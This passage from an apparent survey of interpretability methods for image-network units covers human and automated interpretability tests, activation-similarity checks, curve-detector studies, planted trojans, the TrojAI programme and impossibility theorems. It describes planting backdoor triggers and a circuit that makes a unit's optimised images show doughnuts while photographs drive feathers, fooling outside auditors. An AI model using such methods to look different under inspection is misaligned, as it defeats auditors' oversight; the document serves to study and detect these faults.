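People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, even though they pointed least accurately and agreed with one another least on this network. Researchers had often treated its features as a prime example of interpretability.

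The pointing task comes close to testing whether people can predict a response to a new input, and they can't answer it by elimination. Features that were active in small, well-defined areas were easier to point to. The correlation between this property and the pointing score was 0.91 across the six networks, though six is a small sample. The "correct" places come from a heatmap method that only estimates where a feature is active. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, the order of the networks was similar but not identical (a correlation of 0.71).

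This study does not rank optimised images against photographs either, since every participant saw both.

### Replacing the judges with a program

Experiments with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that takes the same forced-choice test.

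The program uses DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look. It calculates each test image's average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Let D be this result for the correct test image minus the result for the other one. The program's probability of choosing correctly is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−αD))

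and the average over 20 trials is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). The constant α, which the researchers fitted to a small share of the human data, controls how quickly the score rises with D. They give its value as 0.16, but this seems to be a divisor rather than a multiplier. As a multiplier it would keep every score below 0.66, because D cannot exceed 4, whereas the reported scores go up to 0.99. If D is 0.4, dividing by 0.16 gives a more plausible score of 0.92.

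The MIS agrees well with human results. For single units the correlation was 0.80, close to 0.82, the researchers' estimate of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the human data. The researchers also used the score to choose new units to test. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 highest-scoring and the 42 lowest-scoring units that nobody had tested, then recruited 236 people to test them. As predicted, people did better on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and worse on the low-scoring units.

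They used the program to compare more than 70 million units in 835 networks, and estimate that using human judges would have cost over a billion dollars. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. The nine networks in the 2023 study had shown no such trend for photographs, and Colin and colleagues found no significant relation among their six, but a trend of this size is easy to miss in a small sample. Much of the difference between networks came from a minority of units on which the program did little better than chance.

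The researchers also followed a ResNet-50 through training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data, then declined while its accuracy improved. They suggest that networks first learn simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replace them with more complex ones. However, the score was already above chance before training, when many units seemed to respond to colour, so a unit can be somewhat predictable even when the network has learned nothing.

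*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) encodes a unit's examples with another model, then calculates how clear their common theme is and whether they contain several distinct themes. Its user studies compare these measures with human perception.

Such programs share the weaknesses of the tests they replace. The program that computes the MIS can answer correctly by elimination, as people can, and the main MIS results use only the most extreme test images. The score doesn't take into account the weights or the unit's response to altered images, so a high score means that the unit's strongest images look alike and differ from its weakest ones. The BERT neurons whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset would probably score well on a text version of this test if each test used only one dataset.

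## Tests on the network itself

Researchers can run a picture through the network, instead of asking people about it, and compare the resulting activations with those from real photographs. They can also plant a fault in a network, so that they know the right answer, and see whether the pictures reveal it.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

If an optimised image for "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), using images optimised with the 2017 recipe. They studied only the last layer, where each unit stands for one class, so it is clear what the unit should detect.

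The researchers picked ten classes at random and made ten optimised images for each. They ran these and ImageNet photographs through the network, leaving out photographs it misclassified, and recorded the activations at 138 layers and sub-layers. For each pair of images they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks a layer's activations by size for each image and compares the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. Comparing every pair in all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used a sample.

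Two photographs of the same class have some correlation r_same, and two photographs of different classes have a lower one, r_diff. Geirhos and colleagues used these as the ends of a scale. If r is the correlation between a photograph and an optimised image for its class, the score is

(r − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Suppose that a layer has four units and that a photograph of a cat gives the activations 9, 5, 2, 0. Other inputs might compare with it like this:

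| Input | Activations | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Another cat photograph | 6, 7, 1, 0 | 0.8 |
| Photograph of an aeroplane | 2, 5, 9, 0 | 0.2 |
| Optimised image for "cat" | 40, 3, 25, 10 | 0.4 |

The optimised image scores (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.33. Its activations are much larger than those of the photographs, but this does not affect the score, which depends only on the order of the activations.

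The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of Inception-V1 and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the optimised images were hardly more similar to photographs of their own class than photographs of unrelated classes were to each other. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

One possible explanation is that optimised images simply look unusual. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues set the two ends of the scale using other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for standard classifiers, and NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than the optimised images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. So either unfamiliarity doesn't matter here, or optimised images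 are much further from ImageNet than even NINCO is.

### What a low score means

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how networks process natural images. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that images optimised by one method for the class units of one network produce unusual activations in most of the earlier layers. They acknowledge that other networks could give different results. Results could also differ for units inside the network, because an image passes through fewer layers to reach them.

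The scores for some layers may also be fragile, because when r_same and r_diff are only 0.02 apart, a change of 0.01 in r moves the score by half the length of the scale. Geirhos and colleagues left out the layers where the two were less than 0.01 apart, but this still allows quite small gaps. The comparison also treats each position separately, so a cat's ear on the left and the same ear on the right count as different activations.

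A more basic difficulty is that a network can apply the same computation to very different activations. For example, a unit might output 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄, where the four values are activations in the previous layer. Among inputs of a given length, the unit responds most strongly to the one proportional to (4, 3, 2, 1). The input (1, 2, 3, 4) has the same length as (4, 3, 2, 1) but the opposite order, so their rank correlation is −1. The unit applies the same weights to both, and outputs 30 for (4, 3, 2, 1) and 20 for (1, 2, 3, 4). An optimised image would therefore fail the check completely even though it showed these weights correctly.

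In a network with ReLUs, two inputs can also switch on different units, and then the network applies different affine maps to them. Rank correlation does not distinguish this case from the previous one. Comparing which units each input switches on would come closer to testing whether the network treats the two inputs the same way.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that a high score doesn't prove reliability either. If a unit detects only the grass under the cows in the training photographs, a realistic optimised image of a cow on grass would pass the check but still mislead people about what the unit detects.

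### Images made to resemble photographs inside the network

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) responded to the check in *Prototype Generation* with a new method for making class images. It adjusts the pixels directly instead of using Fourier waves, and penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels. It starts from an image for which the network gives every class about the same probability. They also tuned the random shifts and distortions from the 2017 recipe to make the activations more natural.

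They compared each image's activations with the average activations of 100 photographs of its class. Over 11 classes, the mean rank correlation was 0.54 for their images and 0.50 for single photographs. For three example classes in ResNet-18, their images scored 0.53 to 0.61, while images from the 2017 recipe scored 0.22 to 0.33. Low similarity is therefore avoidable in optimised images.

A synthetic image can do better than a photograph because any single photograph has peculiarities that disappear in the average of 100 photographs. An image with few peculiarities can therefore be closer to that average than most real examples are. Such an image is typical of the class but not necessarily realistic. Tagade and Rumbelow tuned their method for similarity, so their good scores are weaker evidence than the same scores would be for a method designed without the check in mind.

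The same caution applies to VITAL, which matches the activation statistics of its images to those of real photographs. Görgün and colleagues compared images of five dog breeds by their activations in the layer before the output. VITAL's images were in the middle of the photographs of the right breed, while images from the Fourier recipe were clustered at a single point far from any photograph.

Görgün and colleagues also had each network classify the optimised images made for its own class units. ResNet50 assigned only 21% of the Fourier images and 29% of the MACO images to the intended class, compared with 99.9% of VITAL's. The low figures are surprising because the Fourier and MACO methods try to raise that class's score. Görgün and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features in the images cause these errors. However, Fel and colleagues had found that other classifiers recognised most of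 the MACO images made for a ResNet, so the results probably depend heavily on the settings.

### Outside auditors

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images are misleading, while its accuracy barely changes (from 69.1% to 68.7% in one case). Regulators and other outside auditors should therefore not treat such images as reliable evidence about a network someone else trained.

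They advise using optimised images to explore a network rather than to confirm a conclusion, and always alongside other methods such as dataset examples, though they add that people can manipulate dataset examples too. These cautions matter because developers have begun to propose pictures as evidence for safety reviews. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) shows, for each feature in a "slightly curated" set, the four image patches that activate it most. Some of these features respond to runway markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, and the paper describes the pictures as evidence that a certification reviewer can inspect directly. A reviewer would learn more by choosing the features and test images independently.

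### The case of the curve detectors

The best evidence for optimised images comes from *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), a detailed study of ten neurons in Inception-V1. The study argues that each of these neurons detects curves of a particular orientation. The neurons are only a few layers from the input, so the study does not conflict with the low scores of the class images.

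In Cammarata and colleagues' study of curve detectors, the optimised images always showed curves, even when the search rewarded variety. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one neuron, 3b:379, showed clocks, so dataset examples alone could suggest that it detected clocks. The researchers therefore traced which features in the previous layer had activated the neuron, and found that they were the curves in the photographs.

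Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into four groups, without seeing how strongly the neuron responded to them: curves of the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves turned by more than 45 degrees, and images without a curve. These labels matched the activations well. Curves like the one in the optimised image produced the strongest activations, flat or slightly rotated curves produced weaker ones, and curves facing the wrong way produced the most negative pre-ReLU values.

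Cammarata and colleagues tested the interpretation in two further experiments. In the first, they rotated images. Each neuron's response rose and fell smoothly around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped responding another started. A plot of a neuron's response against the angle is called a tuning curve. In the second, they drew artificial curves with different orientations, radii and colours. Some simple drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Colour and brightness made little difference, and sharp angles gave weaker responses that grew as the corners became rounder.

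Someone who has seen only the optimised image could predict most of these results, so this comes close to the prediction test. The neuron's weak responses are harder to predict. Neuron 3b:379 is active in about 11% of cases, usually only slightly, and many of those images have no obvious curve. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted images by their contribution to the neuron's average activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%. They attribute the rest to noise and to labelling errors, such as subtle curves that a person misses. Tiny changes in a drawn curve could also change the response by several standard deviations.

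*Curve Circuits* (2021) explains how the network detects curves, based on its weights. To test the explanation, the researchers built artificial neurons by hand on the same principles. On drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, these neurons responded much like the network's own. This is a demanding test, since a wrong explanation would be unlikely to produce working curve detectors.

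The ten neurons are a favourable case because curves are easy to draw and the neurons are close enough to the input for researchers to follow every connection back to it. Even so, the work took months instead of the week Cammarata and colleagues had expected, although they say they understood the basics at first glance. One layer further on, a neuron seemed to detect upward curves but also responded at two other angles. Its dataset examples showed that it detects the round tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

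### Planting faults and looking for them

For most units nobody knows the right answer, so researchers have created cases where they do. Pearce and colleagues' recovery of a hidden labelling rule from bilinear weights was one example. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors, which they call trojans, in a ResNet50. They used three kinds of trigger:

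| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the trojans worked |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch pasted into the image | Smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar pattern gives "vizsla", a dog breed | 82–100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the image | Fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points. Unlike a dataset example, an optimised image might reveal a trigger that no available photograph contains.

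For each trojan, Casper and colleagues used nine methods to generate images for the wrong class, such as "bullfrog", and showed people the ten best images from each method. Participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A thousand people took part. For each method, 100 people saw only its images, and another 100 saw images from all nine.

The best single method led people to the right trigger 49% of the time. The Fourier recipe showed no convincing success, but a version that draws the image with a small network instead of Fourier waves was among the better methods. Showing people all the images together worked best, though not by a statistically significant margin. No method was generally successful with the style triggers.

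Casper and colleagues also made images for the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that most raised the wrong class's score. These images helped less than those for the class unit itself. The researchers suggest that the network uses several neurons together to recognise a trigger, and that each neuron's image also contains features unrelated to the trigger. So a correct picture of a neuron may still reveal little about what the whole network does.

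The most successful methods came from research on adversarial examples. They generate a patch, rather than a whole image, that causes the wrong answer when pasted into photographs of other things. This probably helps because the class unit responds to at least two things, so an image that maximises the score for "bullfrog" can show only frogs and no emoji.

The task was in some ways easier than real debugging, because the researchers already knew which class was affected and the participants only had to recognise the trigger in a short list. Casper and colleagues also note that networks tend to learn planted faults especially strongly, so ordinary faults may be harder to find. But 12 trojans and one style of question are a small basis for rejecting a method, and Casper and colleagues warn against concluding too much from a failure.

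### The competition

The ResNet50 contained four more trojans whose triggers Casper and colleagues kept secret, and these became part of a public competition. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe the results. One task was to beat the 49% record, which a team led by Jieun Yun did. The other was to identify the four secret triggers by any means:

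| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |

The last two entries found all four. RFLA-Gen2, from Yun's team, trains an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong answer, and penalises patches that look like the target class. TextCAVs, which produces no pictures, uses CLIP to turn a word into a direction in the network's activations, then measures how much a small change in that direction would affect the class score. It can therefore quickly test any concept that someone can name.

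Both of these entries also compared the faulty network with a clean one. TextCAVs ranked concepts by how much more they affected the faulty network, and Yun's team looked for classes that only the faulty network confused. Someone who suspects a fault in an ordinary network may have no clean version to compare it with.

Prototype Generation, Tagade and Rumbelow's method, found three of the four triggers. They report in the competition paper that maximising the class score alone tended to hide the planted features behind the ordinary features of the class. They changed the objective to reduce this effect, but it was still visible in their images. An image can therefore produce natural-looking activations without showing everything the unit responds to.

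Across the 2023 study and the competition, at least one method worked for each patch and natural-object trigger. The style triggers were still very hard to find. Casper and colleagues could not tell whether the methods were failing or people can't recognise such triggers.

### Recent tests with a known answer

Some newer tests use networks whose subject is known in advance. *SpiderNets* (2025) studies networks that predict how much fear a picture causes, and generated 500 images optimised for the output of one of them, a ResNet. A standard ResNet classifier without the fear training ranked a spider-related class first for 83.8% of these images and in its top five for 97.2%. The images clearly contain something spider-like that another network can recognise. But whenever the classifier labelled an image as a spider, the label was "tarantula", so the set gives little idea of how the fear-trained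 network responds to other spiders.

Other tests score heatmaps, which mark the parts of a given image that affect the output. If a heatmap covers only half an object, it may be a bad explanation, or the classifier may use only that half. *ShapBPT* (2026) removes this uncertainty by replacing the classifier with a formula whose output is the visible share of the object's pixels, so the correct heatmap is known exactly. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) instead trains a classifier on pictures of cars with a small white square in one corner. The classifier's heatmaps can then highlight that corner even when the square is absent. They show which part of the image the classifier has learned to use, but someone still has to work out what it detects there.

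The largest set of tests comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Teams had to detect which of the networks they received contained trojans, and the organisers then ran the teams' methods on hidden test cases. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares two main approaches.

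Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in the weights without running any inputs. It is fast and works best on small networks when the investigator has similar networks for reference. It is much less effective on large networks, because a trojan changes too small a part of the network to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the trojan, much like the search for an optimised image. It needs far more computation than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, particularly as the networks grew larger.

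A search can sometimes find the right input without any examples of it, which qualifies the argument in *Weight Oracles* that investigators should read weights because they cannot know which inputs to try. But methods that worked for images often failed for text, and Reese and colleagues consider detecting trojans in large language models an unsolved problem, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

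The search methods also found faults that nobody had planted. Networks can learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can sometimes exploit these as they would a trojan. The methods can help find such shortcuts, but without a planted trigger there is no known answer to check the result against.

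## What can be proved from a unit's strongest input

Experiments cover only the networks, units and people tested. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also asked what anyone could work out from a unit's extreme responses, however carefully they look. They proved theorems that apply to every function of a given kind, whereas their sanity check compared activations in one network.

### The best possible pictures

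The input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as the pixels of an image, and the unit's activation f(x) also lies between 0 and 1. A user receives the input x_min that activates the unit least, the input x_max that activates it most, and the activations f_min and f_max at those inputs. A real user gets less than this, because a real search may stop at an input that is not the strongest. The user must predict f(x) for every other input from these four items. Geirhos and colleagues call any rule for making these predictions a decoder. It could be a computer program, or a person who looks at the two pictures and forms an expectation.

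A decoder's score is its largest error over all inputs. One decoder does not use either picture and always outputs the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2. Every activation lies between f_min and f_max, so this output is never off by more than half the range, which is 0.5 if activations run from 0 to 1. The pictures help by this measure only if some decoder that uses them can guarantee a smaller error.

### Two functions with the same extremes

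By Theorem 1, no decoder can, even if the user knows that the unit belongs to a neural network. The proof uses two functions, which for a single pixel x can be

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x)

Both are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so the user receives the same four items for both. But f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises, while f₂ has already reached 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 the true values are 0 and 1, and any prediction is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. (Because of the flat stretches, neither function has a unique minimum and maximum. A slight tilt would fix this and hardly change the values.)

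This pair covers several kinds of function, since neither f₁ nor f₂ falls as x rises, both are piecewise linear, and a network can compute each with a single ReLU. Training could also produce either one. If the labels are 1 with probability f₁(x) and 0 otherwise, f₁ is the best possible solution to the training task, and the same is true of f₂ if the probability is f₂(x).

Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, in which the user only has to say whether f(x) is closer to f_max or to f_min. The same pair of functions rules this out too, because at x = 0.5 one is at its minimum and the other is at its maximum.

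### What the user would have to know

Geirhos and colleagues then asked how much a user must already know about the function before the extremes become useful:

| What the user knows about f | Can the user predict f(x)? | Can the user tell which extreme is nearer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that fits its training task perfectly | No | No |
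| It is Lipschitz, with a known limit L on how fast it changes | No | Only if L is small |
| It is piecewise affine | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine, with more than one input | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that the user can predict every function of that kind at every input. "No" means that every function, apart from special cases such as constants, shares its extremes with another function that the user would predict incorrectly.

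A Lipschitz bound can be more useful than its row in the table suggests. A function is Lipschitz if its value changes by at most L times the largest change in any pixel. Suppose again that f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. If L is 1, f(x) must equal x, so the user can predict every value. If L is 1.2, f(0.5) must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so a guess of 0.5 is off by at most 0.1. If L is 2, both f₁ and f₂ are possible, and the user must again guess halfway between them.

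Ordinary image classifiers have adversarial examples, so their L is large. Networks trained to resist them should have a smaller L. This may partly explain why people did better with optimised images from such a network in the 2023 experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues.

Convexity helps less than the published bound suggests. The graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Geirhos and colleagues prove only that the error for convex functions can reach a quarter of the range, which leaves open whether some decoder does better than guessing the midpoint. But a convex function can stay at 0 until x = 0.99 and then rise to 1. At x = 0.99 it gives 0, while f(x) = x, which is also convex, gives 0.99, so any single prediction is off by at least 0.495 for one of them.

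### Two affine units

The affine row is the most surprising, because an affine function of many inputs is about as simple as a unit can be. Take two units that each look at two pixels:

f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

f′(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

The units f and f′ both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white, at (1, 1), and their minimum of 0 when both are black, at (0, 0). A user who sees only these extremes can't tell the units apart, even though f gives 0.9 for the input (1, 0) and f′ gives 0.1. Any unit whose two weights are positive and add up to 1 has the same extremes, so the response to (1, 0) could be anything between 0 and 1.

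With pixels limited to the range from 0 to 1, the strongest input of an affine unit has a white pixel wherever the weight is positive and a black one wherever it is negative. It therefore reveals the sign of each weight but not the size. The weights themselves distinguish f from f′ and determine the response to every input. The same is true of the combined weights of a deep stack of affine layers, because the layers merge exactly into one. For a bilinear layer, the eigenvectors and their eigenvalues together determine every response.

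This example is not in the paper. For affine functions of two inputs, Geirhos and colleagues prove their result only when the extremes lie at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their proof treats the function as recoverable whenever one extreme is at (0, 0), but f and f′ show that it may not be. The theorem is still correct, and the impossibility holds in more cases than the theorem covers.

Whether an optimised image reveals a unit's weights can depend on how the search limits the image. The optimised images of Erhan and colleagues copy a first-layer unit's filter because their search limited the length of the image rather than the value of each pixel. Among inputs of length 1, the strongest for f is about (0.99, 0.11) and the strongest for f′ is about (0.11, 0.99), each proportional to that function's weights. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that without pixel limits the strongest input of an affine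 function would reveal its weights, and that a penalty during the search could have a similar effect.

### Worst cases and ordinary photographs

Under the theorems, a decoder fails if it gets a single input badly wrong, but most users would be content to be right most of the time. Suppose a user assumes that f(x) is closer to f_max whenever x is closer to x_max. Since f₁ passes 0.5 at x = 0.75 and f₂ passes it at x = 0.25, this rule gives the right answer for 75% of inputs with either function, but it still fails by the standard of Theorem 2.

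The same rule can also be inaccurate on average. For a function that stays at 0 until x = 0.99, it is wrong almost half the time. If the function may rise and fall freely, the rule can be wrong nearly everywhere.

Restricting the predictions to natural photographs does not remove the problem, as one can see from the circuit that Geirhos and colleagues used to make a classifier's optimised images misleading. It combines a unit D that responds to doughnuts, a unit F that responds to feathers, and a detector E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from the optimiser. The new unit computes

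A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k)

where k is larger than any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, the first term vanishes and A equals F. For an optimised image, E is 0, the second term vanishes and A equals D. The optimised image of A therefore shows doughnuts, although in photographs the unit responds to feathers. The detector was right 99.5% of the time, and 99.2% of the time on images from a network trained to resist adversarial examples, so a somewhat smaller L does not prevent this.

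Someone has to build such a circuit on purpose. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training produces similar pairs by accident, but they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. Determining how often networks do learn them would require knowing which functions training tends to find, which is a very large unsolved problem.

In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people predicted better than chance from optimised images. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because people's expectations may happen to suit the functions that networks learn. They add that for every function a person predicts correctly, there is another with the same extremes that the person would get wrong, and that nobody knows how to tell in advance which of the two they are looking at.

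How much this matters depends on how common the second kind is in trained networks. If it were as common as the first, people would have done no better than chance even on the most extreme test images. Their near-chance results on less extreme images suggest that the knowledge they bring to the pictures is of little use beyond the easy comparisons.

### More pictures, or simpler units

Geirhos and colleagues argue that their results also apply when a user sees more than two pictures, whether optimised images or dataset examples, because two piecewise affine functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ close to those peaks. Extra inputs help with simpler functions. In the two-pixel example, the response to (1, 0) is enough to identify the unit. Identifying an affine unit that takes all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit as input requires 785 suitably chosen inputs and their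 exact activations.

Even a large set of strong examples leaves one side of a description unchecked. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that responds to pets, and six test images showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three. Checking descriptions only against those three measures recall, on which "animal" scores as well as "pet". Precision also depends on the other images, and it is lower for "animal":

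| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Oikarinen and colleagues used this to test scoring methods. They randomly removed half of a concept's labels, or added wrong ones, and checked whether the score dropped. Only five of 18 methods passed both tests, among them IoU, F1 and ordinary correlation. Scoring a description only on highly activating inputs, which they call perhaps the most common approach, did not pass.

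The table of function classes suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand from pictures, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this in Inception-V1. They took 84 units for which Zimmermann and colleagues had measured how well people predict from optimised images. For each unit, they started from the 20 photographs that activated it most strongly, ran the usual search for 512 steps and measured the angle between successive gradients. An affine unit has the same gradient everywhere, so its angle would be zero.

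Units with smaller angles at the start of the search were somewhat easier for people (a rank correlation of −0.36). Including later steps weakened this correlation. A second measure, the distance of the whole search path from a straight line, had no relation to people's scores (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary, which is fair because the one clear correlation is the best of several they examined.

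They see two ways forward. One is to stop searching for the strongest input. VITAL moves in that direction by matching the activation statistics of real images, but with any method that shows a finite number of images, a black-box function could still do anything on other inputs. The other is to make much stronger assumptions about the network, for example by building it so that its units are closer to linear. Bilinear layers take this second approach, and researchers interpret their weights instead of images.

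### Guarantees for typical inputs

Similar limits apply to explanations of single predictions. Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributes to the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that, for a large family of these methods, any set of scores is compatible with very different model behaviour close to that input, provided the range of possible models is rich enough.

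In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study several kinds of explanation for models of tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some previously possible combination of outputs on a random sample of inputs. A gradient at one point is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope can change immediately beside that point. It becomes informative if the user knows that the slope changes only gradually. For rich classes of functions, the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. The paper does not cover optimised images, but its results follow the same pattern as the table by Geirhos and colleagues.

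One case from Günther and colleagues shows how strict this standard is. An "anchor" is a rule such as "if income is above a and age is below b, the answer is yes", together with the share of matching inputs for which it holds. An anchor with a 95% share counts as uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can give any answers on a finite sample and still agree with the rule on 95% of all matching inputs. But someone who applies the rule to a random matching input will be right 95% of the time. Günther and colleagues leave a version of the standard based on high probability instead of certainty to future research.

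Yan and colleagues proved limits that provide guarantees of that kind for descriptions of units. The limits require no assumptions about the network, so they hold even for a black box. They are consistent with Theorem 1 because the user sees randomly drawn images rather than extremes, and the guarantee covers the average over images from the same source rather than every possible input.

Suppose someone concludes from an optimised image that a unit is active when a photograph shows fur, then tests this rule on 1,000 random photographs and finds it right on 900. With 95% confidence, the rule's accuracy on further photographs from the same source is between about 86% and 94%. This holds wherever the rule came from, as long as the person fixed it before drawing the test photographs.

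Choosing the best of many descriptions makes the result somewhat less certain. With 10,000 images and 1,000 candidate concepts, the true accuracy of the chosen concept is, with 95% confidence, within 4.6 percentage points of the best on the list. If the score is instead the share of activating images that show the concept, only the activating images count. For a neuron active on 5% of the 10,000 images, the limit on each score's error rises from 2.3 points to about 10. Yan and colleagues' method can also return a set of concepts that contains the right one with a known probability. But this assumes that the right concept is on the list and beats every other by a known margin, and a user can rarely be sure of either.

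We can also calculate a unit's average output from its weights, without any test images. If two pixel values are independent draws from a standard bell curve, the edge filter (1, −1) followed by a ReLU has an average output of 1/√π, or about 0.56. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this to fully connected networks with several layers. The paper's program describes the activations at each layer by their averages, their correlations and further numbers that measure how far they depart from a bell curve, and calculates how each layer changes these numbers, up to the output.

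For wide networks with random weights, Wu and colleagues prove that this method can reach a given average accuracy with far less computation than running random inputs through the network, and that the saving grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but in experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was in some cases more than 100 times as accurate as sampling with the same computation. Its advantage was largest for rare outputs, which a random sample is likely to miss.

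This result gives a guarantee about typical behaviour from the weights alone, for networks whose layers do not merge. It applies to untrained networks with normally distributed inputs, and extending it to trained networks and real data is still an open problem. Because the result is an average over inputs, it does not help predict the response to a particular photograph.
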